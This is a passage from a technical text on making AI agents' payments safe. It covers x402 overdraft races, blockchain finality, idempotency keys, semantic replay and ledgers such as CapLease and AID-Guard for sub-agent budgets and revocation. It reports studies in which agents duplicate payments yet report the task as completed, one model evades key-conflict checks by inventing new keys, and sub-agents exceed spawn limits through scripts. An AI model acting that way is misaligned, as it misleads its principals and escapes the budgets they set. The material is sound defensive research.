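Ling and colleagues tested this scheme on an AI service built by the company Thirdweb. Before starting work, the service checked only that the buyer's remaining allowance was at least a tenth of a cent. The researchers sent 50 simultaneous requests on an allowance of one cent. All 50 passed because no payment had yet reduced the allowance when the checks ran, and the service delivered answers worth 4.7 cents. Only four payments settled, for about a tenth of a cent in total, leaving 98% of the value unpaid.

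The test violated two conditions. The payments did not cover the price, which breaks value consistency, and the service did costly work before anyone had locked the money, which breaks execution conservation. The seller paid for the computation, but the buyer's limit held throughout, so an owner who watched only the agent's spending would notice nothing wrong.

The paper attributes the 46 failed payments to the exhausted allowance, but its figures don't quite fit that explanation. About nine-tenths of the allowance was left, and the failed requests cost a tenth of a cent each on average, so several more should have settled. Thirdweb's default configuration may also have contributed, because it accepted only ten settlements per second but allowed verification to run much faster. When the researchers tested that mismatch separately, the service answered all 50 requests and collected payment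 for five. A service can therefore go unpaid for some requests during a busy period, even if every buyer is honest and has enough money.

The `upto` scheme is still rare. The registry listed 39 such items from eight sellers in June 2026.

A seller who charges afterward must also decide how much to charge. A reasoning model's hidden tokens can make two identical answers cost the seller very different amounts. Suppose an answer costs between *C*min and *C*max to produce, and the seller sets one price *P* from the visible text alone. An ordinary buyer may pay *P*/*C*min times the true cost, and a buyer who provokes long hidden reasoning may receive *C*max/*P* times what they paid for. The product of these ratios is *C*max/*C*min at any price, so lowering one raises the other. If costs range from 1 to 16 cents, a price of 4 cents keeps the larger ratio as small as possible, but either side can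 still lose by a factor of four.

Ling and colleagues proved that no price based only on visible output can do better. The theorem does not apply if the seller also charges for the hidden tokens, but the buyer must then trust a count they cannot check.

### Delivering before the payment is final

A blockchain collects transactions into blocks, and its participants sometimes replace the most recent blocks with a different version, which may erase a payment. Each block added on top of the payment's block makes this less likely, so a seller can wait for several blocks before treating the payment as final. If the seller delivers a forecast before then and the payment disappears, the seller can't take back what the buyer has already read.

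Li and colleagues simulated sellers that delivered before any confirmation, with a 5% chance that the payment would later disappear. Sellers went unpaid in up to 5.18% of 5,000 requests, and in 4.70% with a shorter network delay. These rates mostly reflect the assumed 5% chance, and both are close enough to it for the difference to be chance variation. The researchers saw no natural reversals on the public test network, so the simulation does not indicate how often sellers lose money this way.

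Their theorems are more useful, because they tell a seller what waiting can and cannot achieve. Let ε(*k*) be the chance that the blockchain replaces *k* or more blocks. If the seller delivers only after *k* confirmations and the facilitator reports them honestly, the chance of an unpaid delivery is at most ε(*k*). If that chance shrinks exponentially, as e^(−α*k*), a seller who will accept a risk of *p* needs

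*k* ≥ ln(1/*p*) / α

Each further tenfold reduction in risk then costs the same number of extra blocks.

Waiting for more confirmations does not help if the facilitator reports finality too early. If it does so with probability μ and payments disappear with probability *q*, the seller goes unpaid with probability at least μ*q*, however many confirmations it asked for. A seller can avoid relying on the facilitator's report by reading the blockchain itself.

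For Base, the blockchain that carries more than half of x402's transactions, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three blocks for purchases under $1 and at least 12 for those over $10. Base adds a block every two seconds, so these waits are about 6 and 25 seconds. With a block every 12 seconds, they grow to 34 and 145 seconds. The recommendations assume a value of α that the researchers did not measure. A central operator orders Base's transactions and later records them on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. A cautious seller might therefore wait for Ethereum to make them final, which takes minutes.

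Settlement can also stall before it reaches a blockchain. *Facilitator issues*, a help page from the digital asset custody company Fireblocks, describes payments that never complete because the settlement is waiting for manual approval. An agent's gate may have approved the purchase long before, but the payment is still held at the seller's own gate.

### When the buyer loses

The agent's owner can lose money. In the fixed-price scheme, anyone who sees the signed authorization can submit it to the blockchain. Li and colleagues did this on the test network before the seller's facilitator could. The payment reached the seller's account, but the facilitator's attempt failed because the nonce had already been used. The seller's server treated this as a failed payment and refused the request, so the buyer paid and received nothing.

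The seller could prevent this loss by looking up the nonce on the blockchain before it refuses. A stricter fix is to name the facilitator in the signed authorization and have the contract reject submissions from anyone else. The standard that defines these transfers already includes a variant that only the payee can submit, and recommends it for such cases, but x402's fixed-price scheme requires the variant that anyone can submit.

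A slow confirmation can have the same result without an outsider. If the facilitator stops waiting and reports a failure while the payment is still pending, the payment may go through a moment later.

An `upto` authorization exposes the owner further, because the individual charges carry no nonce. Ling and colleagues found that someone who copied a $1 authorization for a service costing one cent per call could make up to 99 more calls at the owner's expense. The total stays within the limit the owner signed, but the owner receives the answer to only one call.

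### Claiming each payment once

The simplest fix is for the seller or facilitator to record a payment as claimed before anyone delivers. Ling and colleagues propose three states for each nonce: unused, pending and used. The nonce moves from unused to pending in one atomic step, so only one of several simultaneous requests can proceed. It becomes used when the blockchain confirms the payment.

Li and colleagues proved that a seller can prevent a payment from being reused for the same item for a time *L*. To do so, the seller atomically claims the pair of payment identifier and item before delivery, keeps the claim for *L*, and accepts only payments dated within *W* of the current time, where *W* is less than *L*. The theorem does not cover reuse after the claim expires. A payment dated *W* ahead stays acceptable for 2*W*, so the seller should keep the claim for longer than that. The claim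 also covers only one pair, so the same payment could still buy a different item unless the buyer's signature names the item.

Every server that can deliver must share the record of claims. On Solana, another blockchain that x402 uses, the official software keeps a record of recent payments for 120 seconds, but only in the memory of one process. Figment, which operates a facilitator, has a separate error code for a payment that another copy of its service has already reserved.

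Sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol marked a payment token as used too early, before requesting settlement from the payment service, according to *Show Me Your Settlement State Machine* in the newsletter insumermodel. If settlement failed, the token stayed marked, so the shop rejected the buyer's legitimate second attempt and lost the sale, even though no money had moved. Marking the token as pending during settlement avoids this, provided that the software returns it to unused only when it has confirmed that the payment can no longer go through.

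### Locking the money or holding back the answer

Claiming a payment prevents reuse but does not guarantee that the money will still be there when the payment settles. That requires the equivalent of a card hold. Ling and colleagues suggest transferring the buyer's maximum payment into escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone, before the seller starts work. When the work is done, the escrow pays the seller the actual cost and returns the rest to the buyer. The transfer removes the money from the buyer's wallet, so later requests can't rely on the same funds.

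This adds a blockchain transaction and its delay to the start of every purchase, which makes little sense for a forecast that costs one cent. x402's *Batch Settlement* describes a scheme in which the buyer makes one deposit, by default five times the maximum price of a request, for many purchases. With each request, the buyer signs a voucher for the total owed so far, and the seller delivers without waiting for the blockchain. The seller later redeems only the latest voucher.

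The deposit removes the overdraft but gives the seller a deadline. A buyer can withdraw unspent money after a delay, so the seller must redeem its vouchers before then. In the documentation's example, the delay is one day and the seller redeems vouchers every minute. If the redemption software fails for more than a day, the seller could lose everything it has not yet redeemed. The buyer cannot use the money for anything else while it is on deposit.

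A seller can also do the work, hold the answer until the payment settles, and then deliver it. This needs no deposit and stops a buyer from getting anything for free. But a buyer can still make the seller waste computation, and the buyer has to wait for the complete answer instead of reading it as the model writes it. Settlement took a median of 1.1 seconds in Ling and colleagues' tests.

To keep the live text, the seller can settle at intervals and stop if a payment fails. Shorter intervals limit the loss but require more settlements. If an answer averages *T* tokens, each settlement costs *c*, each token sells for π, and a fraction *q* of buyers fail to pay, then settling every *D* tokens costs about

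(*T*/*D*)*c* + *q*π*D*

per answer, which is lowest when *D* = √(*Tc*/(*q*π)). The researchers settled every 1,000 tokens, which limited the loss to $0.001. They put the network fee at about $0.002 per settlement, so at those prices each settlement cost twice the most it could save. The method suits expensive answers better.

In the paper's tests, the defenses together added 28 milliseconds to each request and reduced peak throughput by 8%. The 28 milliseconds apparently exclude the wait for the blockchain, since one settlement alone took over a second. No attack succeeded in what the paper calls 500 adversarial trials, but its breakdown lists 200 of those as ordinary or reasoning-heavy queries.

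### Signing the purchased item

None of these measures stops a payment for one item from buying another at the same price. Both studies recommend adding the item to what the buyer signs. Ling and colleagues would include a digest of the whole web request, as in the approvals that bind an exact tool call.

Tying a transfer authorization to a request takes little computation, but wallets, sellers and facilitators all have to adopt the same format. The token's contract fixes the authorization's fields, so adding one requires a new contract or an extra one in front of the existing contract. A wallet could perhaps avoid changing the contract by deriving the nonce from the request, because the contract accepts any unused value, but sellers would still have to check the nonce.

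### What signed mandates add

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It defines mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed. Mandates can accompany a card payment or an x402 payment, but AP2 does not move money itself.

In the original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate with the exact items, price and seller. A user who will be absent first signs an intent mandate, which describes what the agent may buy and within what limits. A third kind, the payment mandate, shows the bank or card network that an agent is involved.

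A cart mandate ties the payment to specific items, which x402's signature does not do, as long as the seller checks that the mandate and the payment belong together. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the mandate's signatures also give both sides evidence to help show whether the user, the agent or the seller departed from the agreement.

But a signature remains valid even if the user has since withdrawn consent, the wallet no longer contains the money or someone has already used the mandate. If an agent presents one intent mandate to two sellers at once, each sees a genuine signature and a price below the limit, so the sellers or their payment services have to check a shared ledger of what the mandate has already paid for. Ling and colleagues cite a study that found reuse and context-binding problems in AP2 much like those in x402 and addresses them by checking nonces when the payment runs.

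### Repairs since the studies

According to the Linux Foundation (2026), Coinbase has handed x402 to the x402 Foundation, which began operating on July 14, 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google. Both research teams had privately reported their findings to Coinbase, and Ling and colleagues also informed Thirdweb.

The clearest repair is the 120-second record, which the developers merged in March 2026 to address duplicate settlement on Solana. GitLab's *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (2026), dated the day after the merge, warns sellers about facilitators that run outdated software for Solana payments. It does not name the flaw, but the timing suggests duplicate settlement. x402 also now has an optional payment identifier for payments that need to be safe to repeat. Crypto APIs' *x402 merchant facilitator* describes using it to settle a repeated request only once.

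The Agentic AI Foundation's September example followed the second version of the protocol but still lacked item binding, because its signature left out the item.

Four Pillars' *centralized responsibility is all x402 needs* reports on a study of 15 major facilitators that found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the operators have fixed. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026) reports that in October the security firm V12 described three critical flaws that the foundation had repaired on August 18. One was that the default client had no spending limit, so it could sign away the buyer's full wallet balance if a seller asked for it. The client now refuses any payment above $1 unless the developer changes the setting. Another flaw let a facilitator accept a Solana transaction that moved no money.

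The foundation published no security advisory for these three and did not identify the changes as security fixes in its release notes. Operators may therefore have to test for a particular flaw to find out whether it is gone.

A cap on each payment also doesn't limit the total, since an agent can make a hundred payments of $1. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) makes the same point about the spending controls that Cloudflare announced for agents' wallets in August, which limit single payments but leave the application to control sequences of them. The gate still has to use its own ledger to enforce the daily budget.

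### When $60 leaves one wallet and reaches another

Ana's parent agent has $100, and the gate approves a transfer of $60 to a new sub-agent's wallet on a blockchain. The gate should make the money unavailable to the parent immediately, but record it as spent only when the transfer is final:

| Stage | Parent's budget | Sub-agent's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| The gate approves | $40 available, $60 reserved | Nothing yet |
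| The blockchain includes the transfer | $40 available, $60 reserved | $60 pending, none spendable |
| The transfer is final | $40 available, $60 spent | $60 spendable |
| The transfer can no longer happen | $100 available | Nothing |

During the first two stages, neither agent can spend the $60, which is inconvenient but keeps the total at $100 whether or not the transfer goes through. If the gate returned the money to the parent because a confirmation was late, the parent could spend it and the transfer could still go through.

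In the last row, the gate therefore needs proof that the transfer can no longer happen, not just a timeout. A signed authorization of the kind x402 uses can provide that proof because it has an expiry time and a nonce. Once a finalized block is dated after the expiry and the nonce is still unused, no one can carry out the transfer, and the gate can safely release the reservation. If a transfer has no expiry time, the gate may have to hold the $60 until someone investigates.

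The sub-agent should also wait for finality. Under Li and colleagues' recommendation, it should wait at least 12 blocks, or about 25 seconds, for a $60 transfer on Base. Most sub-agents run for much longer than that. If it starts buying earlier and the transfer disappears, its own payments will fail after the sellers have checked its balance and perhaps delivered. Ana would still have her budget, but the sellers who relied on the transfer would bear any loss.

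## Lost replies, retries and approvals used twice

An unused nonce and an expiry time can prove that a blockchain transfer will never happen. For most other payments, an agent can rely only on the service's reply. Suppose Ana approves a $500 transfer to a supplier, the agent sends it, and the connection drops before the payment service replies. The agent can't tell from its own records whether the money moved. Ana may pay $1,000 on an approval for $500 if the agent sends the transfer again, but the supplier may get nothing if it doesn't.

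### What a timeout can mean

A timeout has three common explanations. The request never reached the service, the service paid but its reply got lost, or the request is still on its way and will take effect later.

An agent can tell whether a payment has already gone through by checking the account before it retries. In a case from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo. The first payment returned an error after the money had moved. In one run, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and went on to the other seven coworkers. In another, it paid the first coworker again. That emptied the Venmo balance, so the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. The task's scorer missed the extra payment because it checked only who had received money and that each payment was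 $200.

Checking the account doesn't help while the payment request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that checking alone can't prevent duplicate payments unless the service limits how long a request can be delayed. Any agent that always completes a payment within ten minutes when its original request is lost must send the payment again within that time. If the original request is only slow and takes effect after an hour, the agent sees exactly the same things for the first ten minutes, so it still sends the second payment, and both go through.

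Li also measured how often agents duplicate an action, using six simulated services, nine models and 25,930 runs. The stronger models, told to perform every action exactly once, duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. They did so in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice without producing an error. Waiting before the check worked well when the delay was short and known. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

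### Keys that make a retry safe

The established remedy is an idempotency key, a stable identifier that lets the sink recognize a repeated request and return the first result instead of acting again. The agent can then resend a transfer with the same key without knowing why the reply is missing, and the sink executes only the first copy it receives.

In Li's simulation, only some services accepted keys at first. When all of them did, the models attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Automatic retries without keys lowered the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. These retries came from a software layer that silently repeated failed requests, as many client libraries do.

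According to *Idempotent requests* by the payment company Stripe, the first version of its interface saves the first response to a request and returns it to every later request with the same key and parameters, even if that response was an error. Stripe rejects a request that has the same key but different parameters. It keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. Once a key is deleted, a request that reuses it can start a new payment.

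Chargebee, a billing service, recognizes a repeated request for 30 minutes, and Lead Bank for 48 hours. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* lists a 30-day limit for the company's newer interface. For the older one, it advises retrying with the same key for up to 24 hours, then checking what happened instead of retrying again. Switching to a new key is unsafe while the outcome is unknown. An agent that resumes Friday's payment on Monday is too late to rely on the old key under any of these limits except the 30-day one.

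A protocol can also omit the key. ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents, requires a key on its ordinary web interface. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), ACP's interface for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, accepts a completed checkout without one. In the study's formal model, a replay could repeat the payment and the order. The proposed fix would make the key mandatory and tie it to the caller, the checkout and the exact request.

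### A fresh token for an old decision

Many gates give the agent a single-use token with each approval. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment gate that marks a token as consumed in its ledger, so a second use fails. This protects the token but not necessarily the decision behind it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show how one decision can still pay twice:

1. Ana confirms one $500 transfer, and the gate issues token A.
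2. The agent uses token A, the service pays, and the gate marks the token as used. The reply gets lost.
3. The agent asks the gate for permission to make the same transfer.
4. The gate finds that Ana has confirmed this transfer and issues token B.
5. The agent uses token B, and the service pays again.

Each token worked only once, as designed. An idempotency key wouldn't help if the gate generated a new key with each token, because the service would process the two requests as unrelated.

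Xu and colleagues call this failure semantic replay. It occurs when a system issues, admits or carries out an authorization more often than its permitted count, even though no token works twice. Other failures can also produce a second $500 transfer, but they need different repairs:

| Failure | How the second transfer happens | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of an old token | Someone presents token A again | A record that token A is used |
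| Semantic replay | The gate issues token B for the same decision | A lasting record of the decision and its uses |
| Two workers pass one check | Both present token A before the gate marks it as used | One atomic step that checks and marks the token |
| Duplication after a crash | A worker pays, crashes before recording it, and pays again on restart | The same idempotency key on both attempts |

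Xu and colleagues tested how often agents propose an action again after an uncertain outcome. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes, and ran every combination of model, action and four uncertain outcomes three times, for 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8%. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart.

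These rates are much higher than Li's 0.5%, but Xu and colleagues counted repeated proposals, whereas Li counted repeated effects among strong models that could usually check the result first. It is also reasonable for an agent to ask again when the original transfer may have failed, and the gate only has to respond without granting a second transfer.

A gate that tracked only tokens issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated proposals. This follows from the gate's design, so the result illustrates the flaw but doesn't show how many deployed gates have it.

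### How CapLease counts uses of a decision

CapLease, which Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, works after the gate has checked that an action is allowed. It controls how many times the resulting authorization can be used. An authorization is

α = (σ, *e*, *b*)

where σ is the action, *e* is the confirmation event and *b* is the permitted count. The action includes the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects, all in canonical form. The confirmation event is the particular occasion on which Ana said yes. The token's identifier is not part of the authorization, and neither is the agent's session, so restarting the agent doesn't give it another transfer.

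The record of Ana's decision might look like this:

```
record         r-208
action         transfer 500.00 USD to acct-9310, for Ana
confirmation   c-57
permitted      1
slot 1         issued
```

Each permitted use has a slot, which goes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The gate computes the action's identity from the complete request and confirms that event c-57 covers it. The ledger allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets record r-208 back, with no additional slot.
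2. **Prepared.** A worker asks to use the slot. A compare-and-swap changes it from issued to prepared, provided that nobody has revoked it. If two workers ask at once, only one succeeds. The ledger also creates the idempotency key *k* = *H*(record, slot, tool), a hash of the record's identifier, the slot number and the tool's name.
3. **Committed.** The worker sends the transfer with *k*, and the service returns a receipt that contains the same key. The ledger checks the receipt and marks the slot as committed.

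If the worker crashes after preparing the slot, the ledger doesn't show whether the service has paid. Recovery therefore resumes the prepared slot and sends the same request with the same key. If the service has already paid, it returns its first result. Otherwise, it makes the payment. If the original request is still on its way, its matching key prevents a second payment. Returning the slot to "issued" would be unsafe, because another worker could then treat the transfer as new.

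Ana may also withdraw her approval while the transfer is under way. Revocation and preparation both change the same slot, so the ledger puts them in order. No worker can prepare the slot if the revocation comes first, but after preparation the revocation is too late, and recovery continues with the existing key. The service could then make the payment on a retry after Ana has withdrawn her approval, even if the original request never arrived. CapLease limits the number of payments but leaves a check-to-use gap between preparation and payment.

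### Which limit depends on the sink

Let *N*issue be the number of slots that the ledger makes available for an authorization, *N*admit the number that workers prepare, and *N*effect the number of effects in the world. CapLease aims to guarantee

*N*effect ≤ *N*admit ≤ *N*issue ≤ *b*

The unique record keeps the number of issued slots within the permitted count. The compare-and-swap stops workers from preparing more slots than the ledger issued. Both limits hold whatever the payment service does, as long as the ledger is reliable and each confirmation has a stable identifier. Restoring the ledger from an old backup could break them, because it might show a used slot as available.

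The limit on effects, *N*effect ≤ *N*admit, also depends on the sink. If the service ignores or has forgotten the key *k*, a retry after a lost reply can produce a second payment from one prepared slot. The proof assumes that the service enforces the key, which in practice means remembering it for as long as recovery may retry. The gate therefore has to store the retry deadline with the slot and stop retrying after that.

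If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, the gate can be set not to retry. According to AWS documentation, its software for resuming interrupted workflows repeats an unfinished step by default. AWS recommends an "at-most-once" setting, with retries disabled, for steps such as charging a payment card. A crash then can't cause a second charge, but it may prevent the first, so someone has to check whether the card was charged.

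### Tests of CapLease

Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve points of failure. With a sink that honored the key, they found no duplicate effects or excess admissions, and no used authorization became available again. With a sink that ignored keys, duplicates appeared if the software stopped after the effect but before the receipt, as the inequalities predict.

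They also tested permitted counts of one, two, five and ten in 7,896 cases and found no violations. The agents could still use the full permitted count in all 1,128 legitimate configurations, so the system did not pass by refusing everything. The ledger's steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and eight workers together completed 4,650 operations per second.

CapLease also has to recognize when two calls have the same effect. The researchers wrote 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects, covering 27 high-risk tools. Canonical rules written for each tool reduced the number of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized from 45 (13.9%) to three (0.9%). The rules never treated two different effects as the same, although a test of this size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1%. An unrecognized repeat looks like a new action that Ana hasn't confirmed.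 The gate should refuse it or ask her again, but if it asks, she might approve the same transfer twice.

Four other published defenses allowed semantic replay in all 282 workflows of a comparison test. Three check whether an action is authorized but don't count its uses. The fourth, SUDP, issues single-use grants. It stopped every attempt to reuse a grant but issued a new one for the same decision.

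CapLease gives the worker a signed document containing the authorization's terms. To test whether the document matters, the researchers built Server Ledger, a version with the same records and state changes that keeps the terms on the server and gives the worker only a signed reference to them. It prevented the same failures in every test. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record, and a gate with a central database can have it without adopting a new kind of token. The signed document is useful mainly when separate components need to read the terms for themselves.

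### A durable outbox and a safe replacement

CapLease retries an uncertain transfer under its original key. But if a transfer has been stuck for days, for example, the agent may need to abandon it and send a different one. *AID-Guard*, also from August 2026, sets out when a gate can safely allow a replacement.

Before contacting the payment service, AID-Guard's gate runs a single database transaction. In it, the gate rechecks the authorization, uses up the permission, records the attempt and stores the exact request in a durable outbox, a table of messages it has committed to send. If the gate crashes before the transaction commits, there is nothing to send. If it crashes afterward, the restarted gate finds the original request and can look up its result or resend it unchanged with the same key, so the agent doesn't have to compose it again.

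If the reply gets lost, the reservation stays charged to Ana's budget while the gate queries the service for the final result. The gate can release the reserved money or transfer the reservation to one replacement, but not both. Before it does either, the service must confirm that the original request had no effect, and a delivery fence must be in place to guarantee that the service will reject the original if it arrives late. Canceling the retry on the gate's side isn't enough, because the original may already be on its way.

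The researchers tried this with Stripe's test system. In 30 cases they canceled a payment, saw Stripe reject a late attempt to confirm it, and then made one replacement payment. In another 30, they sent the cancellation and the confirmation at the same time. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these cases did not test what happens when the confirmation does. Ten crashes between Stripe's cancellation and the gate's record of it also caused no duplicates. Ten similar tests with the email service Resend succeeded too, but there the fence lasts only 24 hours, because that is how long Resend keeps its keys.

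In these tests, a typical action took 6.8 seconds with AID-Guard and 2.9 seconds without it, and recovery from a lost reply took ten seconds on average. Its strictest approvals, each for one exact action, also prevented much legitimate work. Two models completed 41 and 42 of 48 harmless tasks without AID-Guard, but only 20 and 25 with it, mostly because their arguments differed from the approved ones. In a later experiment with more flexible approvals, allowing three uses instead of one raised the totals from 14 and 18 to 22 and 26. Some of that difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that agents often have legitimate reasons to repeat an action.

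Looking up an action's result and preventing duplicates are separate safeguards. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software 100 times just after an action had taken effect. With a ledger and idempotency keys but no lookup, the software never repeated the action but never established whether it had happened. Adding the lookup let the software establish this every time. For Ana's transfer, the gate would use the lookup to decide whether to record the $500 as spent or keep it reserved. The full set of safeguards, which also included tamper-evident logs, cut throughput to about a seventh of its level without any of them.

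### When the second payment is intended

Suppose Ana's agent pays a contractor $60 on Monday and has to pay the same contractor another $60 on Tuesday for a different job. The account and the amount are identical, so the two requests have the same canonical form. The gate has to allow Tuesday's payment but refuse an accidental repeat of Monday's.

A key computed from a request's contents can't distinguish a retry from a new request with the same contents. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes computing keys from selected inputs and returning the first result to any matching request within 24 hours. If those inputs were only the account and the amount, a new payment to a contractor on Tuesday morning could get the result of Monday's payment. The agent would see a success, but the contractor wouldn't receive the second payment. The design in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) openly refuses the second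 request, which at least makes the mistake visible.

Adding the time to the key replaces one error with another. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) includes a time interval in its key. If each interval lasted an hour, two separate intended payments at 10:05 and 10:40 would have the same key, while a payment at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 would have different keys.

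Legitimate repeats were common in the recorded runs examined in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). In these runs, an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. Of 143 such recoveries, 30 caused harm, and 20 of those repeated an effect. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that a key based on the call's contents would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But the key would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 recoveries, most of which caused no harm. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart after a rejected order needed to add the same product again.

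The model could choose the key, since it may have the information to distinguish a retry from a new operation. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in 17 cases with one small model, and it did not measurably reduce harm. The model gave new keys to operations it had already performed, and when the software reported a conflict, the model got around it by creating another key. Li's models did much better, reusing the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests and changing it in only two. None of the 432 caused a duplicate, but both of the others did. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of those caused duplicates. Most of Li's models were stronger, and they repeated single tool calls, whereas the small model had to rewrite whole blocks of code. Even so, software that assigns the key and keeps it across retries avoids depending on the model's memory.

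That software needs something outside the request to identify the payment, such as the debt it settles. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit twice by changing only the key it sends to the payment provider. The system rejects the second charge or passes it on for investigation, because both requests name the same deposit. If each request included an invoice number, the contractor's two jobs would have different keys, and a retry for Monday's job would keep its original key. The gate should take the invoice number from a trusted record, because an agent that can invent invoices could use a new one to pay for the same job twice.

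When a payment has no invoice, CapLease can rely on Ana's confirmations, because her approval on Tuesday is a new event and creates a new record. But if the agent repeats Monday's request after a lost reply and the gate shows Ana a new prompt, she may assume that the payment failed and approve it again. The ledger would correctly record two decisions, and the contractor would receive $120 for one job. While Monday's payment is unresolved, the gate's prompt should warn Ana that an identical payment may already have gone through and let her choose whether to make another.

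Ana could also approve two payments in advance by setting a permitted count of two. The count limits the total to $120 but doesn't tie each payment to a job. If the reply to Monday's payment is lost and the agent retries with the second approved payment, the contractor gets both payments on Monday, and the gate refuses the one due on Tuesday.

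## Sub-agents that share or divide one allowance

When an agent creates sub-agents, it gives them some of its permissions and money. Each sub-agent can then make payments, retry them and create more sub-agents. Ana's parent agent is allowed to spend $100 a day and have up to three sub-agents, and those limits must apply to the whole group. The group can exceed them even if the gate checks each agent's requests correctly.

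### Two requests for the last place

The parent has two sub-agents running, and two of its workers each ask to create another at the same moment. The gate reads the count for each request, sees that two of the three places are taken, and approves both. The parent now has four sub-agents. This is the same race that let two workers overspend one balance, and a conditional update again makes the gate refuse the later request:

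```
UPDATE agents
SET    children = children + 1
WHERE  id = 7
  AND  children < 3
```

The update enforces the limit only if every route to a new agent passes through it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code allows 20 concurrent sub-agents by default. Tasks forked from the conversation and resumed sub-agents count toward this limit but aren't blocked by it, so more than 20 can run at once. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a parent that writes a script to start its sub-agents. Model providers limit tool calls per turn, but running the script takes only one call, and the script can start as many agents as the work requires. The component that starts agents therefore has to check the count.

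Nesting makes the limit ambiguous. If every agent may have three sub-agents and Claude Code's default of three layers applies, the parent can have 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 descendants. If Ana meant three in total, all the agents must share one count.

The gate also needs a rule for when a place becomes free. If it frees a place as soon as a sub-agent stops responding, that sub-agent may come back after the parent has filled the place.

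### A sub-agent that changes after its approval

Ana approves a sub-agent that can read web pages and has a $60 allowance. The gate ties her approval to the creation request, but the sub-agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, model and tools, which can change later. If it gains a payment tool and keeps its identity, it still has the $60 that Ana approved for a web reader.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats each version of an agent as a new generation with its own identity. The identity covers the agent's code and security-relevant configuration, its parent, and a sequence number that never repeats. A changed version starts in quarantine, where it can run tests but has no authority. If the ledger accepts it, one atomic commit disables the old version and activates the new one with the remaining budget. If these were two separate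 commits, a crash between them could leave both versions able to pay.

Restoring an earlier version also creates a new generation, so the agent doesn't regain that version's budget, even if the code is identical.

An agent can also produce two successors. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has a grant to spend 100 units and run in one place. Each successor makes a harmless change and qualifies to inherit the grant, so a gate that checks them separately lets the pair spend 200 units and run in two places. Zhu and Wang's ledger divides what remains of the grant between the two.

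Evidence that a new version is acceptable must come from outside the agent's control, since an agent could otherwise set up several certifiers to approve its own changes. The software gave the expected answer in all 32 test decisions, each run in two kinds of runtime. The researchers chose these cases, so the tests show only that the rules work as designed. The design leaves it to the certifiers to judge whether a code change is harmless.

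### A sub-agent that outlives its parent's grant

Suppose Ana withdraws the parent's permission to buy data while a sub-agent has a purchase waiting in a queue. Stopping the parent doesn't remove the purchase from the queue. *Stop Means Stop* found that in widely used agent frameworks, effects could still occur after a run was cancelled or timed out. Revoking the parent's token may not help either, because the sub-agent may have its own.

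The design in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* withdraws authority at the original grant and at every sink. The ledger first raises the grant's epoch, a version number that increases when authority is transferred, so that no agent can obtain new authority under the old epoch. Each sink also installs a fence that rejects requests under the old epoch, and the system accounts for work in transit between services. In the tests, a previously scheduled effect still went through after cancellation alone and after a change to the ledger alone. The sinks rejected it once they had fences.

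Withdrawing authority from every descendant can stop work that another party has authorized. A shared research agent may work for both Ana's parent agent and another department's agent, with permission from each. When Ana withdraws her grant, only the work that depends on it should end. If a task is to continue under the other department's grant, the ledger must switch the task to that grant in one atomic step. Otherwise, the agent could keep using Ana's authority while appearing to rely on the other grant.

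The ledger can do this only if it has recorded who granted what. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organization revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent's permission depended entirely on that grant, but may proceed if an independent grant remains. A list of current permissions can look the same in both cases. *VERA* (2026) applies the same principle to agents with several parents, so removing one link revokes only the descendants that have no other valid path to authority.

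*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a runtime from Amazon, avoids the problem by giving each agent a single parent. Retiring an agent also retires everything below it, deepest agents first. This is simpler, but it means two departments can't jointly authorize one agent.

### Narrow permissions do not limit total use

Many delegation systems let a parent pass on only permissions that it has. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture in which a sub-agent's permissions, the resources they cover, its budget and its expiry time cannot exceed its parent's.

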